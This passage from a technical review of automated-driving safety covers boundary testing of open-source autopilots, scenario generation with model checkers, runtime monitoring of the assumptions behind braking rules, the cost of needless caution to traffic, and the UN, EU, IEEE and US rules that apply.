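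In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) concentrated on this boundary when testing four open-source autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones supplied with the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. Their method builds on Bozga and Sifakis's division into road, merging and crossing configurations. Each test starts with the ego vehicle at a chosen speed, another vehicle approaching with priority and a third vehicle on the road ahead. At traffic lights, the light replaces the approaching vehicle. The researchers used each autopilot's acceleration and braking to calculate the distances at which it becomes safe to go, then added tests where its behaviour changed. Every test had at least one safe way to drive, so a failure was the autopilot's fault.

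The range of distances that leads to a collision can be narrow. When CARLA's autopilot had to merge from a standstill with a clear road ahead, it waited if the approaching car was up to 13.8 metres away. In every test between 14.4 and 23.8 metres, it pulled out and the cars collided. At 24.4 metres or more, it merged safely. A tester who had tried only 10, 40 and 80 metres would have missed the collisions.

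| Situation | Tests | Accidents | Rule violations | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 403 | 0 | 879 |
| Crossing at a give-way sign | 3,622 | 221 | 1,598 | 0 |
| Crossing at a traffic light | 230 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| All | 14,506 | 1,405 | 1,678 | 879 |

The violations include entering a junction while another vehicle is in it, stopping inside it, and still being there when the side road gets a green light. The other defects all come from Apollo, whose software failed in 667 tests and whose car got stuck in 212.

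Of the tests, 27.3% revealed a defect. The researchers deliberately chose the hardest situations, so this figure is not an accident rate for normal driving. LGSVL's autopilot caused 803 of the accidents and Apollo's only 23, although Apollo also committed 517 violations. CARLA's simulated car could brake unrealistically hard, at an average of 15.6 m/s² from low speed. This is about twice the emergency braking rate used in this field, and it makes critical situations easier to handle.

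These results date from 2024 and are weak evidence about commercial systems, which Li and colleagues accept are probably built with more care. The guard in the previous section was tested on the newer Fail2Drive routes, from 2026. These routes present learned drivers with unfamiliar hazards, but testing on them does not include a search for the distance at which a decision changes.

Boundary testing works best if the autopilot behaves consistently. If it merges safely when the next car is 30 metres away, it should also do so at 50 metres, and the tester can skip the easier case. In some merging tests at 15 m/s, however, Apollo went ahead when space was tight but waited when it had more room, so success in a hard test did not guarantee success in an easier one.

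A model checker can also generate the test situations. *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) lists combinations of movements to test, such as two cars changing lanes around the ego vehicle. For each combination, the researchers use the model checker to try to prove that it can never happen. The checker finds a counterexample, which they turn into a simulation in CARLA.

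A monitor then checks whether the ego vehicle stayed safe and whether the traffic developed as planned. If the traffic followed the plan and the vehicle violated a requirement, the test has found a relevant defect. If the traffic did not follow the plan, the abstract model may be inaccurate, even if the vehicle violated no requirement. Goyal and colleagues do not count such runs towards test coverage, since the intended situation never occurred.

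### Monitoring the assumptions on the road

A rule set that passes all these checks still protects the vehicle only while its assumptions hold. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* acknowledges that some vehicles may not comply with the rules, which would reduce the value of the proof. The reviewer should therefore ask how the vehicle would detect that an assumption had failed, and what it would do next.

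The vehicle can measure its own response time by recording when a sensor detects an obstacle and when the brakes take effect. Suppose the rule for the lorry is based on a response time of 0.5 seconds, but an overloaded computer takes 0.7 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car then needs 52.7 metres instead of 47.0 before it may accelerate. The monitor can put the new value into the formula, and the guarantee still holds if the car has enough room.

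Braking capacity is harder to measure because gentle braking does not show how hard the car could brake in an emergency. The car can use indirect signs of reduced capacity, such as slipping wheels, low temperatures or a brake fault. Hoffmann and colleagues' system can predict some of these reductions.

The monitor often detects a violation by another road user only while it is happening. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s with the RSS gap of 40.4 metres, which allows for braking at 8 m/s² by the car ahead and 4 m/s² by the one behind. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead, the gap is 5 metres too short, and the rear car hits it at 23 km/h. But if the monitor detects the harder braking and the rear car brakes at 6 m/s², it stops with 13.4 metres to spare. The rear car can brake harder because the rule was based on comfortable braking, whereas a rule based on the strongest possible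 braking would leave no such reserve.

When an assumption fails, the vehicle can adjust the numbers in the rule, switch to a rule with weaker assumptions or bring itself to a safe stop. Someone has to choose between these options before the vehicle goes on the road, and also decide when the driving software may take over again. Eberhart and colleagues allow this only once the rule's condition holds with some margin. Otherwise, a car whose gap is close to a required 40.4 metres might repeatedly switch between the driving software and the safety controller.

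The review fails at this step if a rule depends on something the vehicle cannot measure and nobody has chosen a cautious value for it. For example, a merging car cannot measure how quickly the driver on the main road will react.

### Measuring the cost to traffic

In the tests by Li and colleagues, Autoware had no defects in 381 lane-change tests, but it never changed lanes, even when there was plenty of room. A reviewer who counted only accidents would still rank it first in this situation. CARLA's autopilot had 209 lane-change accidents, the most of the four systems, but none at 15 and 20 m/s, because it did not change lanes at those speeds.

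Another driver, a neural network called TCP, was among the top five on CARLA's public leaderboard when Goyal and colleagues tried it. They noticed that it braked to a stop as soon as another vehicle came alongside in the next lane, and considered it too cautious to be worth testing. On a busy motorway, such a car would constantly stop and endanger the traffic behind it.

SMOF's permissiveness check shows whether a useful state is reachable, but not how often the rules will delay traffic. Boundary tests can partly measure this. The tester has already calculated when it is safe to go, so each test in which the vehicle waited but could have gone safely counts as a missed opportunity.

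The reviewer can measure needless braking by replaying each intervention in simulation with the monitor switched off. If the vehicle continues without a collision or a near miss, the braking was unnecessary in hindsight. Some needless braking is unavoidable because a rule has to allow for the car ahead braking suddenly, even though it usually doesn't. The number of needless interventions is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of collisions prevented, and the reviewer can use both to compare parameters or rule sets.

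### What standards and regulators require

The 2022 standard IEEE 2846 lists the kinds of assumptions about other road users that safety models such as RSS must at least consider in a set of common driving scenarios. They include how fast others may drive, how hard they may accelerate or brake, how quickly they may change direction and how long they take to respond. The assumptions must cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour, but the standard doesn't prescribe numerical values or a particular model. A reviewer can use it as a checklist, for example to notice that a merging rule ignores the other driver's response time.

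United Nations Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that drive a car on motorways and similar roads. It requires them to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a slower car that cuts in, it specifies what counts as preventable. If the other car has been visibly moving over for at least 0.72 seconds and keeps its speed, the system must avoid a collision when the time to collision is greater than

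u/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where u is the difference in speed. Multiplying by u turns this into a distance, u²/12 + 0.35u, which is the stopping distance for the lorry plus a short delay. At a difference of 20 m/s, it is 40.3 metres. The regulation thus contains a simple physical rule, but it uses the rule to judge the result and leaves the manufacturer free to decide how the car achieves it. The manufacturer must also document its safety concept for an audit, and the system has to pass physical tests. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026.

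The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to have a system for managing safety, provide evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, and report problems once it is in service. Authorities audit this evidence and carry out tests. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indication of what is safe enough. This is ten times safer than human driving according to the estimate by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but they assumed that society would expect automated vehicles to be a thousand times safer.

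In 2025, the United States had no federal standard for how an automated system must drive. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, without prior government approval. Since 2021, the federal road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Some states, including California, also require permits.

None of these rules requires a manufacturer to derive its safety rules formally or prove them correct. A manufacturer may still submit a proof as evidence, and Krook concludes that the output of formal tools can support a convincing safety argument. The authority would then also have to examine the proof's assumptions about the brakes, sensors and other traffic.
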